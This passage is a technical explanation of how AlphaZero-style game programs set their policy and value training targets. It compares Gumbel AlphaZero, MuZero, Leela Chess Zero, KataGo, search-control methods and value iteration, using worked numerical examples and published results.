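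The proof needs a value for every move, but a search with a small budget has values only for the moves it tried. In the earlier example with true values of 0, 0 and 1 and priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a two-simulation search never tried the only good move. Danihelka and colleagues redesigned the search so that it keeps a guarantee with any number of simulations. They named the result Gumbel AlphaZero, after the probability distribution it uses.

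The program draws a random number g(a) from a Gumbel distribution for each move and adds it to the move's logit. The move with the highest total is a random draw from the policy, and the n moves with the highest totals are a sample of n different moves. The search evaluates these n moves and plays the one with the highest g(a) + logit(a) + σ(q(a)), where q(a) is the move's value and σ is any increasing function. Adding σ(q(a)) can change the choice only to a move with an equal or higher value, so on average the chosen move is at least as good as one drawn from the policy. When there are more simulations than sampled moves, the program divides the simulations into rounds and discards the worse half of the moves after each round. With 200 simulations and 16 moves, there are four rounds.

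With so few moves tried, visit counts would be a poor policy target, and Gumbel AlphaZero does not use them. It first completes the list of values: a visited move keeps its search value, and every other move gets an estimate of v, the average value of the current policy. The target is

π′ = softmax(logits + σ(completed values)).

Visited moves gain probability relative to unvisited ones if they are better than v and lose it if they are worse. Danihelka and colleagues prove that this cannot lower the expected value if the values are correct. In the two-simulation example, the completed values are 0, 0 and 0.2 when the estimate of v is exact. If σ leaves values unchanged, the good move's probability rises from 0.20 to about 0.23, whereas visit counts would make its target zero.

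The Go and chess experiments used a much steeper σ, which multiplies each value by 50 plus the visit count of the most visited move. With this σ, the good move's target in the small example is greater than 0.999. In the three-move example, which has hundreds of visits, C would get almost all the probability instead of 0.65. The prior then matters far less, and the target depends more on the search values being right.

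On a 9×9 Go board, MuZero failed to learn when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with 2. Danihelka and colleagues measured the strength of both with 800 simulations per move. In large runs on full-size Go and chess with 400 simulations, the Gumbel versions performed at least as well as the originals. The guarantee does not cover the size of the improvement. In *MiniZero*, Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023) found that more simulations generally gave stronger programs in 9×9 Go and Othello. They got better results from the same total budget by starting with few simulations per move and increasing the number during training.

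### Improvement operators in 2026

An improvement operator is a rule that turns a policy and a set of values into a new policy. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties of such rules. Greedification means that the new policy has a higher expected value according to the supplied values, unless the old policy already takes only the best actions. Policy improvement means that the new policy actually does at least as well from every state and better from some. Greedification guarantees improvement if the supplied values are the true values of play under the old policy. But search values are estimates, and they describe play guided by the search, so greedification alone does not guarantee that the raw network gets better.

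Oren and colleagues also connect planning with policy improvement more directly, by considering an algorithm that may change the policy only at a limited set of states. They prove that the best possible change is the solution of a smaller decision problem built from those states, with the old policy in force everywhere else. A practical version stops at the edge of the set and uses a value estimate there, much as a search tree does. Solving that version gives a policy at least as good as acting greedily for one step and then returning to the old policy. Imitating a search can therefore improve the policy more than a critic's one-step values allow, if the search comes close to solving its problem and the values at the edge are accurate.

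Their new operator accounts for some moves' values being more uncertain than others. Gumbel AlphaZero's σ uses the same multiplier for every move in a position, so a value based on 3 visits counts as much as one based on 300. Multiplying each value by its own visit count would break the guarantee. For example, a move with a value of 0.4 and ten visits would score higher than a move with a value of 0.5 and one visit. Oren and colleagues instead take each move's advantage, which is its value minus the policy's average, and shrink it when the estimate is uncertain. Moves with a positive advantage still gain weight and moves with a negative one still lose it, which is enough for greedification.

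In 9×9 Go, averaged over five training runs, the new operator made Gumbel AlphaZero 108 Elo points stronger. The advantage was 277 points when the network also predicted a value for each move. The derivation assumes that errors in the values average to zero. Oren and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in a search, where a move can collect many visits partly because its early evaluations happened to be too high. None of these operators can detect that the value head consistently overrates a certain kind of position.

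*Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) identifies a different risk in completed values. They are sound for policy improvement, but they can leave much probability on moves that the search never visited. A program that draws its moves from such a policy may blunder in a game where one bad move loses. The paper proposes keeping the completed values in the training target but restricting actual play to visited moves, so the network learns from a different policy than the one used to play.

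### The sense in which the policy head is not model-free

Grill and colleagues' result shows that imitation and reinforcement learning are not opposites, but it applies only when the network guides the search it imitates. This is the case in the full AlphaZero loop, where each target is a penalised step away from a recent version of the network's policy. In Anthony and colleagues' first Hex experiment, the teacher was a fixed search that did not use the network, so its visit shares were not such a step. That experiment used the same loss but was closer to ordinary supervised learning.

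*Self-Improvement for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (Pirnay and Grimm, 2024) places its method at the intersection of reinforcement and supervised learning. The method trains networks on problems such as finding a short route through many cities. It samples many solutions from the current network, keeps the best one and trains the network to imitate it. The true score of a finished solution therefore determines the training data, whereas AlphaZero does not use the game's result this way in its policy target.

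Whether an update is model-free depends on the source of its information, not on its form. The policy head's update has the same general form as that of MPO, a model-free algorithm, but its target comes from continuations that the search simulates using the rules of the game as a model, not from what happened in play. The policy head is therefore trained to imitate the search and receives no direct model-free training signal, even though the whole loop is reinforcement learning.

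Imitating a search can also teach the policy head a move before the network can play the following moves well, because the search supplies them. REINFORCE, by contrast, reinforces a move only if the network already plays the following moves well enough to benefit from it.

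## The value target: predicting who won a game played with search

The value head learns from the result z of the game that the program actually played. Training reduces the squared difference between z and the head's prediction v. The policy head learns instead from continuations that the search simulated.

### The prediction that minimises the error

The same position can lead to a win in one game and a loss in another, so no single prediction fits every label. If m is the mean result of the games that pass through a position, the average loss for predicting v there is

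E[(z − v)²] = Var(z) + (m − v)².

The variance of the results, Var(z), does not depend on v, so the loss is smallest when v equals m. This is why Silver and colleagues describe AlphaZero's v as an estimate of the expected result. In a game without draws, a prediction of v corresponds to a winning chance of (1 + v)/2. If draws are possible, a prediction of 0 could mean either a certain draw or an even chance of winning and losing.

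### No simulation in the target

The program plays the game to the end and scores the final position by the rules, so the label z contains no simulated continuation or network prediction. Averaging the results of many games played with a policy is called Monte Carlo estimation, and it is the oldest model-free way to estimate that policy's value. *A0C* (2018), a paper that adapts AlphaZero to continuous actions, calls the full-game result an unbiased but high-variance signal. Unbiased means that the average of many labels approaches the true value for the player that produced the games. Targets computed from search values or the network's own predictions also contain the errors of those predictions.

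Resignation is a small exception. To save computation, AlphaGo Zero resigned a game when the search's value fell below a threshold, so the result of those games depended on the value head. Silver and colleagues disabled resignation in 10% of games to measure how often the program would have resigned a game it could have won, and set the threshold to keep that share below 5%.

The estimation is therefore model-free, but it averages the results of a player that searches at every turn. Silver and colleagues describe self-play as a way to evaluate the search policy, which they call much stronger than the network's own. Giving the search more simulations would change who wins, and so what the value head learns to predict, even though the loss and the definition of z would stay the same.

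### A position that needs a sacrifice

In some positions, the player to move can win only by giving up a piece and then finding several precise moves. If the network plays both sides with search, that player might win 95 of 100 games and lose 5, for a mean result of 0.90. If the network plays both sides without search, the same player might win 30 and lose 70, for a mean of −0.40. The training games are played with search, so training pushes the value head toward 0.90.

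At a prediction of 0.90, each win pulls v up with a strength of 0.2 and each loss pulls it down with a strength of 3.8, so 95 wins and 5 losses balance. The average squared error is still 0.19, the variance of the results, because no individual game has a result of 0.90. A prediction of −0.40, which would be correct for the raw network's play, has an average squared error of 1.88.

The head has to make this prediction from a single evaluation, without running a search. Suppose that half the positions that look like this one differ in a small way that makes the sacrifice fail, and that the search player's mean result in those is −0.50. A head that cannot tell the two kinds apart does best by predicting 0.20 for both, but its mean squared error is then 0.49 higher than if it predicted the correct mean for each. Any computation that separates the two kinds can lower the loss, whether it recognises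 a pattern or represents the moves that follow, so the value target indirectly trains the head to recognise what a search would find.

If the search prefers the sacrifice, the policy target puts most of its weight on that move, while the value label of +1 does not identify any move. All of the winner's positions get the same label, before and after the sacrifice, including those where the winner had just made a mistake that the opponent failed to punish. The network can learn which features matter only by comparing many won and lost games.

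A game result can also reflect more than a single search could find. The search player runs a new search at every turn, so a result sixty moves later depends on sixty searches, most of them from positions nearer the end. If the first search only slightly prefers the sacrifice, but a search three moves later clearly shows the win, the policy target contains only the slight preference even though the results include the wins. However, a win that the search player never finds doesn't affect the results. If the player always overlooked the sacrifice and lost 80 of 100 games, training would push the value head toward −0.60.

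Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Search Teaches Style*, tested how much a network learns when only the training search changes. They trained AlphaZero-style programs on Go and on Gomoku, in which players try to get five stones in a row. In some runs, a rule-based module adjusted the priors at the root of each training search to favour urgent tactical moves. The module's output never entered the network, and the loss and rewards stayed the same, so the network could learn the tactics only from the search's targets and the games it produced. Li and colleagues then removed the module and gave every network the same 32-simulation search. In Gomoku, programs trained without the module found 13.8% of the necessary defensive moves, while programs trained with the module restricting the search to forcing moves found 26.3%. In Go, the figures were 0.6% and 33.8%.

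The module changed both the visit counts and the game results, so the experiment does not isolate the value target. In Gomoku, though, the policy head was apparently not the only part that learned. Its probability for tactical moves rose only from 2.5% to 3.4%, while their share of the search's visits doubled from 5% to 10%. The extra visits probably came from changed evaluations inside the search, which depend on the value head and on the priors deeper in the tree. The learning was also narrow, and looks more like pattern recognition than a general ability to calculate. In a separate comparison, the guided training gave an advantage of 17.3 percentage points on defences with familiar shapes but only 1.3 points on new ones.

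### Perfect play, the search player and the raw network

The sacrifice position has three different values, depending on who plays both sides:

| Player on both sides | Value of the position |
|---|---|
| Perfect player | +1 |
| Search player | 0.90 |
| Raw network | −0.40 |

The original AlphaGo had a separate value network that learned to predict the results of games played without search. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) wrote that they would ideally like to know the value under perfect play. In practice, they trained the value network on games that their strongest policy network played against itself, choosing each move from a single evaluation. For AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, DeepMind switched to the results of fast games played by AlphaGo itself and repeated the process several times.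 AlphaGo Zero turned this process into a continuous loop.

The search player's value need not lie between the other two. For example, a position might be lost against a perfect defence that is too deep for the search to find. Because the search player plays both sides, the side that should lose could win most games from there. A positive prediction for that side would be correct for the search player but wrong for perfect play.

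Boige and colleagues compared AlphaZero value heads with exact solvers, which give the value under perfect play, for Connect Four and for Hex on a 7×7 board. Raising the number of simulations in self-play from 32 to 512 brought the heads closer to the solvers' values. This is expected if the heads learn the search player's value and a stronger search player is closer to perfect. Even with 512 simulations, the heads were less accurate than a network trained on one-step backups. The remaining error could come from imperfect play in the training games or from the heads failing to learn the results of that play.

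Tic-tac-toe makes it easier to separate value errors caused by weak play from those caused by scarce training data. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero until it played optimally with search, then checked the value head on every legal position. The value head made many large errors, and in some won positions it confidently predicted a loss. The errors were greatest in positions that the training games had rarely or never reached. Weak play can't explain much of this, since the search player was already optimal. The errors arose mainly because the head had few or no labels for those positions and generalised poorly to them.

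Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found a similar pattern in Connect Four. The value head's error, measured against a solver's values, tended to be larger in positions that occurred less often in play. Those positions are mostly late in the game, so the value head was more accurate in common openings than in rare late positions, even though a solver needs much less time for the late ones. Larger networks were closer to the solver's values.

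### Exploratory moves and older games

The search player is also weaker in training games than in tournaments, because training adds root noise and, early in the game, samples moves from the visit counts. These exploratory moves can change the label of any position that comes before them, but they affect later positions only by determining which ones occur.

Suppose the 95 wins in the sacrifice example describe play without exploration. Suppose also that an exploratory move misses the sacrifice in one training game in ten, and that those games average −0.60. The average over all training games is then 0.75. This is the correct value for the player that explores, but it understates how well the same program does when it always plays its most visited move.

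*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) measures how well a value head predicts results with and without exploration. For AlphaZero on a 9×9 Go board, the average squared error was 0.293 on positions from ordinary self-play games and 0.244 on positions taken from inside the search tree and then played out without exploration. Trudeau and Bowling attribute the lower error to the absence of randomness, although the two sets of positions also differ.

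Removing exploration creates another problem in games with draws. *Search-contempt* (2025), a paper on training AlphaZero-like engines with less computation, describes self-play at different temperatures with 1,000 visits per move. A low temperature produced high-quality games that were mostly drawn. A higher temperature lowered the quality of play but produced about as many decisive games as draws. When almost every label is 0, for a draw, the value head gets little information about which positions are better.

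Older games also affect the average. AlphaGo Zero generated 25,000 games per iteration and trained on the latest 500,000, so the results came from 20 iterations of self-play. The program does not replay old games when the network improves. If half the games through the sacrifice position came from an older player with a mean result of 0.20, and half from the current player with a mean of 0.90, training would push the value head's prediction toward 0.55. The prediction would move toward 0.90 only as new games replaced the old ones.

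This delay matters most early in the game. Near the end, the result is usually decided, so older and newer players produce similar labels. The value of an opening position, however, can change as play improves. In Oware, a board game in which players capture each other's seeds, Neumann and Gros found that the largest network's predictions for late positions kept improving during training, while those for early positions improved at first and then got worse. They hypothesize that changes in the value of early positions may explain this decline.

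### One label for a whole game

A 200-move game gives the policy head 200 targets, each from its own search, but gives the value head only one independent result, repeated for every position with the sign set by whose turn it is. If one player blunders at move 40 and the opponent gives back the advantage with a blunder at move 60, every position in between gets a misleading label.

In an even position without draws, the standard deviation of the game result z is 1. The average of n independent results has a standard error of 1/√n, so it takes 100 games to estimate the position's value to within about 0.1. A hundred positions from one game provide less information than positions from a hundred separate games, because they all share one result. In Go, most positions after the opening never occur again, so the network has to learn from the results of similar positions.

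In smaller games, exact repetitions are common enough to use. Boige and colleagues describe an open-source implementation, AlphaZero.jl, that can merge identical positions from different games and average their targets. For the sacrifice position, 100 labels of +1 or −1 would become one target of 0.90.

Before AlphaGo Zero, the shortage of independent labels had already caused AlphaGo's value network to overfit. Silver and colleagues first trained it on complete human games from an online Go server. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and have the same winner, so the network could lower its loss by memorising the winner of each game. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on games it had not seen.

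DeepMind fixed this by training on only one position from each of 30 million games between copies of the policy network. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on the test positions, so the network was no longer memorising much.

This was practical because the policy network needed only about 3 milliseconds to choose a move. AlphaGo Zero's searches took about 0.4 seconds each, and its first training run produced 4.9 million games. Keeping one position per game would have discarded nearly all of the searches, which were the slowest part of generating the games. AlphaGo Zero instead trained on positions from anywhere in its recent games. That run used 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, so each game's result was used as a label about 290 times on average. New games kept replacing old ones, which limited how much the network could gain by memorising results, but there were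 still far fewer independent results than training examples.

### Targeted search control

A program can get more game results from the same number of moves by starting some games from mid-game positions. Choosing where simulated experience begins is called search control. Trudeau and Bowling added it to AlphaZero in Go-Exploit, which keeps an archive of positions. Each game begins from the normal starting position with a small probability λ, and otherwise from a position drawn at random from the archive. The program then plays both sides to the end with search as usual, and uses the result to label only the positions from that starting point onward.

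Trudeau and Bowling tested two sources of positions. One version stored positions that occurred in self-play games. Another stored positions from the search trees of separate games, including positions that neither side reached. They also varied whether the archive kept every position, a random sample or only recent ones, which gave four variants in all.

Go-Exploit's games were shorter on average, so the program finished more of them in each learning step of 4,096 new positions:

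| Game | Program | Games per learning step | Positions per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | AlphaZero | 147 | 28 |
| Connect Four | Go-Exploit | more than 323 | fewer than 13 |
| 9×9 Go | AlphaZero | 75 | 55 |
| 9×9 Go | Go-Exploit | more than 147 | fewer than 28 |

After training, Trudeau and Bowling had each program play games from the normal starting position and measured how well its value head predicted the results. In Connect Four, the average squared error was 0.196 for AlphaZero and between 0.151 and 0.170 for the Go-Exploit variants. In 9×9 Go, it was 0.293 for AlphaZero and between 0.214 and 0.241 for Go-Exploit. Go-Exploit was more accurate even though AlphaZero had trained only on games from that starting position. But each value head predicted its own program's games, so some of the difference could come from Go-Exploit's games being more predictable.

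Go-Exploit also played better. At the end of training, its variants scored between 59% and 64% against AlphaZero in Connect Four and between 64% and 67% in 9×9 Go, counting draws as half a win. A third of the way through training, they scored higher in Go, between 75% and 80%. AlphaZero eventually reached a similar level in Go against a fixed opponent, so the main benefit in that game was faster learning.

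The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from having more independent results. Starting from the archive also let the program visit a wider range of positions, especially late in the game. Because the starting positions already provided variety, most variants worked best with less random move selection, which made the labels less noisy. Trudeau and Bowling think all three changes contributed.

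Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, argue that drawing uniformly from the archive wastes games on positions the program already handles well. Their program selects positions with high regret more often. They define a position's regret as the squared difference between the search's value for the chosen move and the final result, averaged from that position to the end of the game. A small additional network learns to rank positions by regret, including positions from the search tree that have no result of their own.

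Across 9×9 Go, 10×10 Othello and 11×11 Hex, Tsai and colleagues' program was on average 77 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero and 89 stronger than Go-Exploit. Go-Exploit was slightly weaker than AlphaZero on average, so the advantage Trudeau and Bowling found does not carry over to every game and set-up. Tsai and colleagues also continued training a strong 9×9 Go network for 40 iterations. Their method raised its win rate against KataGo from 69.3% to 78.2%, while neither AlphaZero nor Go-Exploit improved it.

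High regret can come from bad luck as well as from a wrong evaluation. In the sacrifice position, an evaluation of 0.90 is correct, but each of the five lost games gives a squared difference of 3.61. Tsai and colleagues reduce this problem by updating a position's regret each time the program starts a game from it, using a weighted average of the old and new figures. If the program usually wins from the position, as its evaluation predicts, the regret falls and the program chooses the position less often.

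## How other systems set their policy and value targets

A system can use AlphaZero's trunk, heads and search but train on different targets. These variants differ in where the information in each target comes from, which player produced the training games, and which parts of the network receive the gradient. Most change the value target, but Gumbel AlphaZero changes the policy target instead.

### Search values in place of game results

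The program in *A0C* chooses continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a motor. It trains its value head toward the highest mean evaluation among the actions at the root, max_a Q(s, a), rather than the final result of an episode.

In the three-move example, where the search gave A, B and C values of 0.20, 0.175 and 0.30, the label would be 0.30. It would be set when the search ended, and a loss sixty moves later would not change it. AlphaZero's label for the same position would be −1 after that loss and +1 after a win. The search value avoids this noise from the game's outcome but includes the value head's errors. If the head overrates the positions after C by 0.10, the label is 0.10 too high, and training teaches the head to repeat the mistake one move earlier.

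The program could have averaged the root values, weighted by visits, which gives 0.26 in the example. *A0C* argues against this because its searches are small and many of their visits are exploratory, so the average would understate the best action's value. But a single lucky evaluation can inflate the maximum. If a fourth move had one visit and an evaluation of 0.50, the label would rise from 0.30 to 0.50, while the average would hardly change.

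*A0C* also trains its policy head on visit counts, but with a different loss. It minimises KL(p‖π), the reverse of the divergence in AlphaZero's loss, and estimates the gradient with REINFORCE. In place of a game result, the update uses the difference between log p(a) and a multiple of the log of the action's visit count. The update looks like a model-free policy gradient, but its information comes from the search.

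On a task that requires swinging a pendulum upright, the program learned best with about 10 simulations per step. Larger searches left time for fewer episodes, and the network trained only after each complete episode. The experiment didn't test outcome targets, so it doesn't show whether search values are better labels. Both heads are trained to imitate the search, with no model-free training signal. The labels still include some true rewards, because the task gives a reward at every step and each simulated path collects several before ending with the network's estimate.

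### Mixing results and search values in Leela Chess Zero

A program can also combine the two labels. If z is the result, q the search's value and w the weight on the search, the target is

y = (1 − w)·z + w·q.

When the search returns the same q each time, the best prediction is (1 − w)·m + w·q, where m is the mean result, and the variance of the label is (1 − w)²·Var(z). With w at one half, 25 games instead of 100 are enough to estimate the mean label of an even position to within about 0.1, but half of any error in q remains however many games the program plays. In the earlier sacrifice position, where the mean result is 0.90, a search value of 0.30 would lower the head's prediction to 0.60.

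The Leela project discussed early on whether to train the value output against q, the search's value estimate. Cyanogenoid (2018), in *Understanding Training against Q as Knowledge Distillation*, compared this with knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to match a stronger teacher's outputs. A network that searches 800 positions should be stronger than the same network with one evaluation, so the search can act as the teacher without a second network. Cyanogenoid favoured also including z, the game result, following experiments by developers at Oracle, because q alone could reinforce its own errors and a limited search misses anything beyond its depth.

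The supporting experiments used a larger network as the teacher instead of a search. On a fixed set of chess games, a 10-block student reached a policy loss of 1.591 without a teacher and 1.546 with a 40-block teacher, whose own loss was 1.496. The student's value error also fell about halfway to the teacher's. With a teacher of its own size, a student learned much faster at first but ended up about as good as a student without a teacher, or slightly worse. Cyanogenoid's argument therefore depends on the search being clearly stronger than the network that learns from it.

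Leela's developers tried the mixture in test52, a run with a small network. Leela Chess Zero's *What's going on with training!* (2019) reports roughly the same strength as the preceding run, test51. But test52 also stopped training the policy head on illegal moves, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mixture. A month later, crem (2019) announced in *End of era* that the main run, test60, would add a fraction of the search's Q to the value target, but didn't specify the fraction. The previous main run, test40, had used only the game result.

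Test60 also changed the value head to predict separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss instead of a single expected result. It made search length variable too, with fewer simulations on obvious moves and more on complicated ones.

It is not established whether later networks kept the mixture. The 2019 posts cannot show how test80, a run that began in 2022, or the networks T82 and BT4 were trained. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes T82's value head as trained on the final game outcome, but only in a one-sentence outline by outside researchers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) also studies T82 and notes that it learned from games an earlier model played using search. For BT4, the settings that Leela Chess Zero lists for a 2024 championship match select a value head called "winner". This suggests that BT4 has more than one value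 head and that this one was trained on game results, but a setting's name is weak evidence about a training target.

Leela Chess Zero's *Networks and Runs* distinguishes official runs, which generate their own games, from contributed runs, which train on games that an official run has already produced. A contributed network therefore learns to imitate searches that other networks guided. BT4, for example, was trained on data from test80. Contributed networks are usually stronger, partly because a contributed run takes one or two weeks instead of months, which leaves time to try more training settings.

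Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, trained networks in this way on stored games from an older run that used 600 simulations per move. Early experiments showed no loss of quality from using a fixed set of games. Their largest network trained on about 15 billion examples from 500 million games of about 200 positions each. This is about 30 examples per game, compared with about 290 in AlphaGo Zero. A large store of old games therefore eases the shortage of independent results, and Monroe and Chalmers saw no overfitting. However, the stored results still reflect the older player's games, even if the new network becomes much stronger.

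### MuZero's later search values and learned model

MuZero searches with a learned model instead of the game's rules, so it can play both Atari and board games. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues described it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2020).

Its value target depends on the kind of game. In chess, shogi and Go it is the final result, as in AlphaZero. Atari games are long and give points along the way, so there the target counts the rewards of the next n steps and then adds the search's value for the position reached:

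z_t = u_{t+1} + γ·u_{t+2} + … + γ^{n−1}·u_{t+n} + γ^n·ν_{t+n}.

Here u is an observed reward, ν is the value at the root of a later search, and γ, set to 0.997, makes distant rewards count slightly less. MuZero uses n = 10. Suppose the program scores one point on the third step and nothing on the other nine, and a search from the resulting position returns a value of 20. The target is then 0.99 + 19.41, or 20.40. It is called a bootstrapped target because most of it comes from the program's own later estimate. The ten observed rewards don't depend on the learned model, but the last term trains the value head to match a search result.

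MuZero's larger difference from AlphaZero is in the third question. MuZero first encodes the current position as a list of numbers, the hidden state. A dynamics function takes this state and an action and produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward. The policy and value heads can read any hidden state, whether it was encoded from a position or produced by the dynamics function. In training, MuZero starts from a stored position and feeds in the next five actions the program took, producing one hidden state after each action. At each of these states, the loss compares the policy output with the visit shares from the search at that later position, the value output with that position's value target, and the predicted reward with the observed one.

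In MuZero, the gradients pass back through all the model's simulated steps, so the policy and value targets train the model as well as the heads. No loss term trains the hidden state to reproduce the board or the screen, so the model is pushed to keep only what helps predict search results, values and rewards. AlphaZero instead simulates moves with fixed rules, and its search lies outside the gradient.

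### Extra targets in KataGo and other programs

KataGo keeps the game result as its value target and visit counts as its policy target, and adds several more predictions. It also changes how it collects the data for both targets.

Wu had KataGo run a full search on a random quarter of turns and a short search on the rest, to give the value head more game results without shortening every search. The limits were at first 600 and 100 simulations. Only the positions with a full search become training examples. The average is 225 simulations per turn, so the same computation produces about 2.7 times as many games as using 600 on every turn, but about a third fewer policy targets. The value head then learns to predict the results of a player that mostly uses short searches.

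KataGo also separates exploration from the policy target. It forces a minimum number of visits to every root move that the search has tried:

n_forced = √(2 · P(a) · N),

where P(a) is the prior after the program adds noise and N is the total number of visits. A noise move with a prior of 0.10 would get at least 13 visits out of 800. After the search, KataGo subtracts the visits that the PUCT rule would not have chosen without the forcing, unless the move turned out well. It also drops any move left with a single visit. The resulting policy target is still an imitation of the search, but with less of the exploration in it.

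Three of the added targets come from the finished game or the next turn:

- Ownership: which player holds each point of the board at the end. On a full board this gives 361 labels per game. Averaged over the points, the ownership loss has the same weight as the result, 1.5.
- Score: the final difference in points. One loss rewards naming the exact score, and another grows with the distance between the predicted and actual scores, so a prediction that is 20 points off costs more than one that is 2 off.
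- Opponent's reply: the policy target recorded on the following turn, with a weight of 0.15.

Ownership and score are model-free targets, since they come from what happened in play, but they are much more specific than the result. If a player loses because a group in one corner dies, the network learns from the result only that something in the position was bad. With ownership labels, the errors are large in that corner and small elsewhere. Wu gives this as the reason such targets help, and suggests a general rule of predicting the parts that make up a desired target.

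KataGo trains its network to predict the opponent's reply, using the search result from the next position as the target. The network doesn't know which move the program will play now, so a good prediction combines the likely moves with the likely replies to each. MuZero's training also uses later search results, but it gives the network the intervening moves. KataGo's target directly rewards information about a future move, while AlphaZero's losses reward that information only when it improves the prediction of the current move or the result.

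Wu measured the effect of each change by removing it and training for about two days:

| Removed from KataGo | Rating after the same computation | Extra training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,329 | 1.00× |
| Ownership and score targets | 1,139 | 1.65× |
| Mixed search lengths | 1,242 | 1.37× |
| Opponent's reply | 1,255 | 1.30× |
| Forced visits and pruning | 1,276 | 1.25× |

The multiples are approximate and come from short runs. Wu notes that the opponent's reply and the pruning made little difference early on and more later, so their effects might be larger in longer runs.

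KataGo doesn't use its ownership and reply outputs to choose moves (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022), but their gradients help train the trunk. Other outputs predict how much the search's value at the root will vary with different numbers of simulations, so part of the network learns how reliable the search is. The KataGo project introduced new output heads for policy and error prediction in 2023, so its current networks differ from those described here.

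Leela Chess Zero added a head that predicts how many moves remain in the game (*Lc0 v0.25 has been released*, 2020). This is another model-free target, and the developers intended it for play as well as training, for example to make the search prefer shorter wins.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) combined the two ideas in a program for limited hardware. Its network also predicts the next position's search policy (weight 0.15) and the remaining length of the game (weight 0.1). The finished program discards both heads, so they add no computation during play. There has been no long, matched training run without them, so their benefit in chess is unknown. The developers set aside other extra targets while they looked for possible interference between them, not because tests had shown harm. Wu's Go runs remain the better evidence that extra targets help.

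### The targets compared

The last row of this table is the program that Boige and colleagues tested against AlphaZero.

| System | Policy target | Value target | Resulting pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Visit shares | Final result | Policy: imitation of search. Value: model-free |
| A0C | Visit counts | Highest search value at the root | Both heads: imitation of search |
| MuZero, board games | Visit shares from a learned model | Final result | Policy: imitation of search. Value: model-free. Both also train the model |
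| MuZero, Atari | Visit shares from a learned model | Ten rewards plus a later search value | Policy: imitation of search. Value: mixed. Both also train the model |
| Leela, test40 | Visit shares | Final result | As in AlphaZero |
| Leela, test60 | Visit shares | Final result mixed with a search value | Policy: imitation of search. Value: mixed |
| KataGo | Pruned visit shares, plus the opponent's reply | Final result, plus ownership and score | Policy: imitation of search. Value: model-free, with more detailed labels |
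| Approximate value iteration | None | Best value one move ahead | Imitation of a one-move search, bootstrapped |

### Outcome targets against one-step backups

Approximate value iteration trains a value function and no policy. Its label for a position s is the best evaluation one move ahead:

y(s) = max_a [R(s, a) − γ·V(f(s, a))].

Here f(s, a) is the position after move a, and R is the game's result if that move ends the game and zero otherwise. The minus sign, which makes this a negamax backup, is needed because V gives the next position's value for the opponent. Suppose the value function alone rates the moves in the three-move example at 0.22, 0.18 and 0.05. The label is then 0.22, from move A, although a full search would have valued C at 0.30. The label can rise only after training has corrected the value of the position that follows C.

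Corrections spread backwards from the end of the game. A position with an immediate win gets a correct label at once, positions one move earlier can get theirs after the next round of training, and so on. If the values were stored in an exact table of every position, they would all be correct after as many rounds as the longest game has moves, which is 42 in Connect Four and 49 in 7×7 Hex. A neural network trained on a sample of positions has no such guarantee.

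The method of Boige and colleagues computes each label by searching one move deep. It simulates the move with the rules and evaluates the result with the network's own predictions. Because the rules serve as a model, the method is not model-free in the sense used here, though Boige and colleagues describe it as learning without tree search.

The researchers trained the value iteration program and their own AlphaZero with the same network body, on the same number of positions, for 2.4 million updates. AlphaZero used between 32 and 512 simulations per move. They ran value iteration 20 times and each AlphaZero setting 5 times, then checked the networks against exact solvers.

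**Value error** is the average absolute difference between a network's prediction and the value under perfect play. Value iteration had the lower error in both games, and its advantage grew during training. The results are plotted as curves without printed values. In Connect Four, where the positions could be sorted by phase and difficulty, value iteration's error was lower or about the same in every group.

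The measure favours value iteration because a one-step maximum is meant to estimate the result of perfect play, while an outcome target reflects the mistakes of the player that produced the games. The AlphaZero baseline also sampled its training moves from the visit counts at a temperature of 1, so exploratory moves affected its labels.

**Policy regret** measures how much exact value a player gives up by choosing its move instead of the best one. It can be low even when a network's values are inaccurate, for example if every value is too high by the same amount. Value iteration, which played the move with the best value one step ahead, had regret close to that of the strongest AlphaZero settings in Connect Four and lower than that of every AlphaZero setting in Hex. Complete games against the solvers gave the same ordering. In direct matches against AlphaZero with 512 simulations, where a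 win counts 1 and a loss −1, value iteration scored −0.09 ± 0.04 in Connect Four and 0.38 ± 0.09 in Hex, which corresponds to winning 69% of the Hex games.

Value iteration needs at most 7 network evaluations to choose a move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex, compared with 512 for the strongest AlphaZero. Training value iteration took about 2 hours in Connect Four, compared with 3 hours to 2 days for AlphaZero, depending on its number of simulations. In Hex, it took about 20 hours, compared with 20 hours to 4 days for AlphaZero. These times come from different machines, so the comparison is rough.

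The researchers then kept AlphaZero's search and policy head but evaluated positions with the other program's value function. The error rate measured against the solver fell in both games at every number of simulations. This is stronger evidence than the value error alone, because it shows that more accurate values lead to better moves even in a search that trained with different ones. In another test, they removed the policy and ran plain minimax search in Connect Four with each value function. Both played better with more depth, and the one from value iteration remained much stronger.

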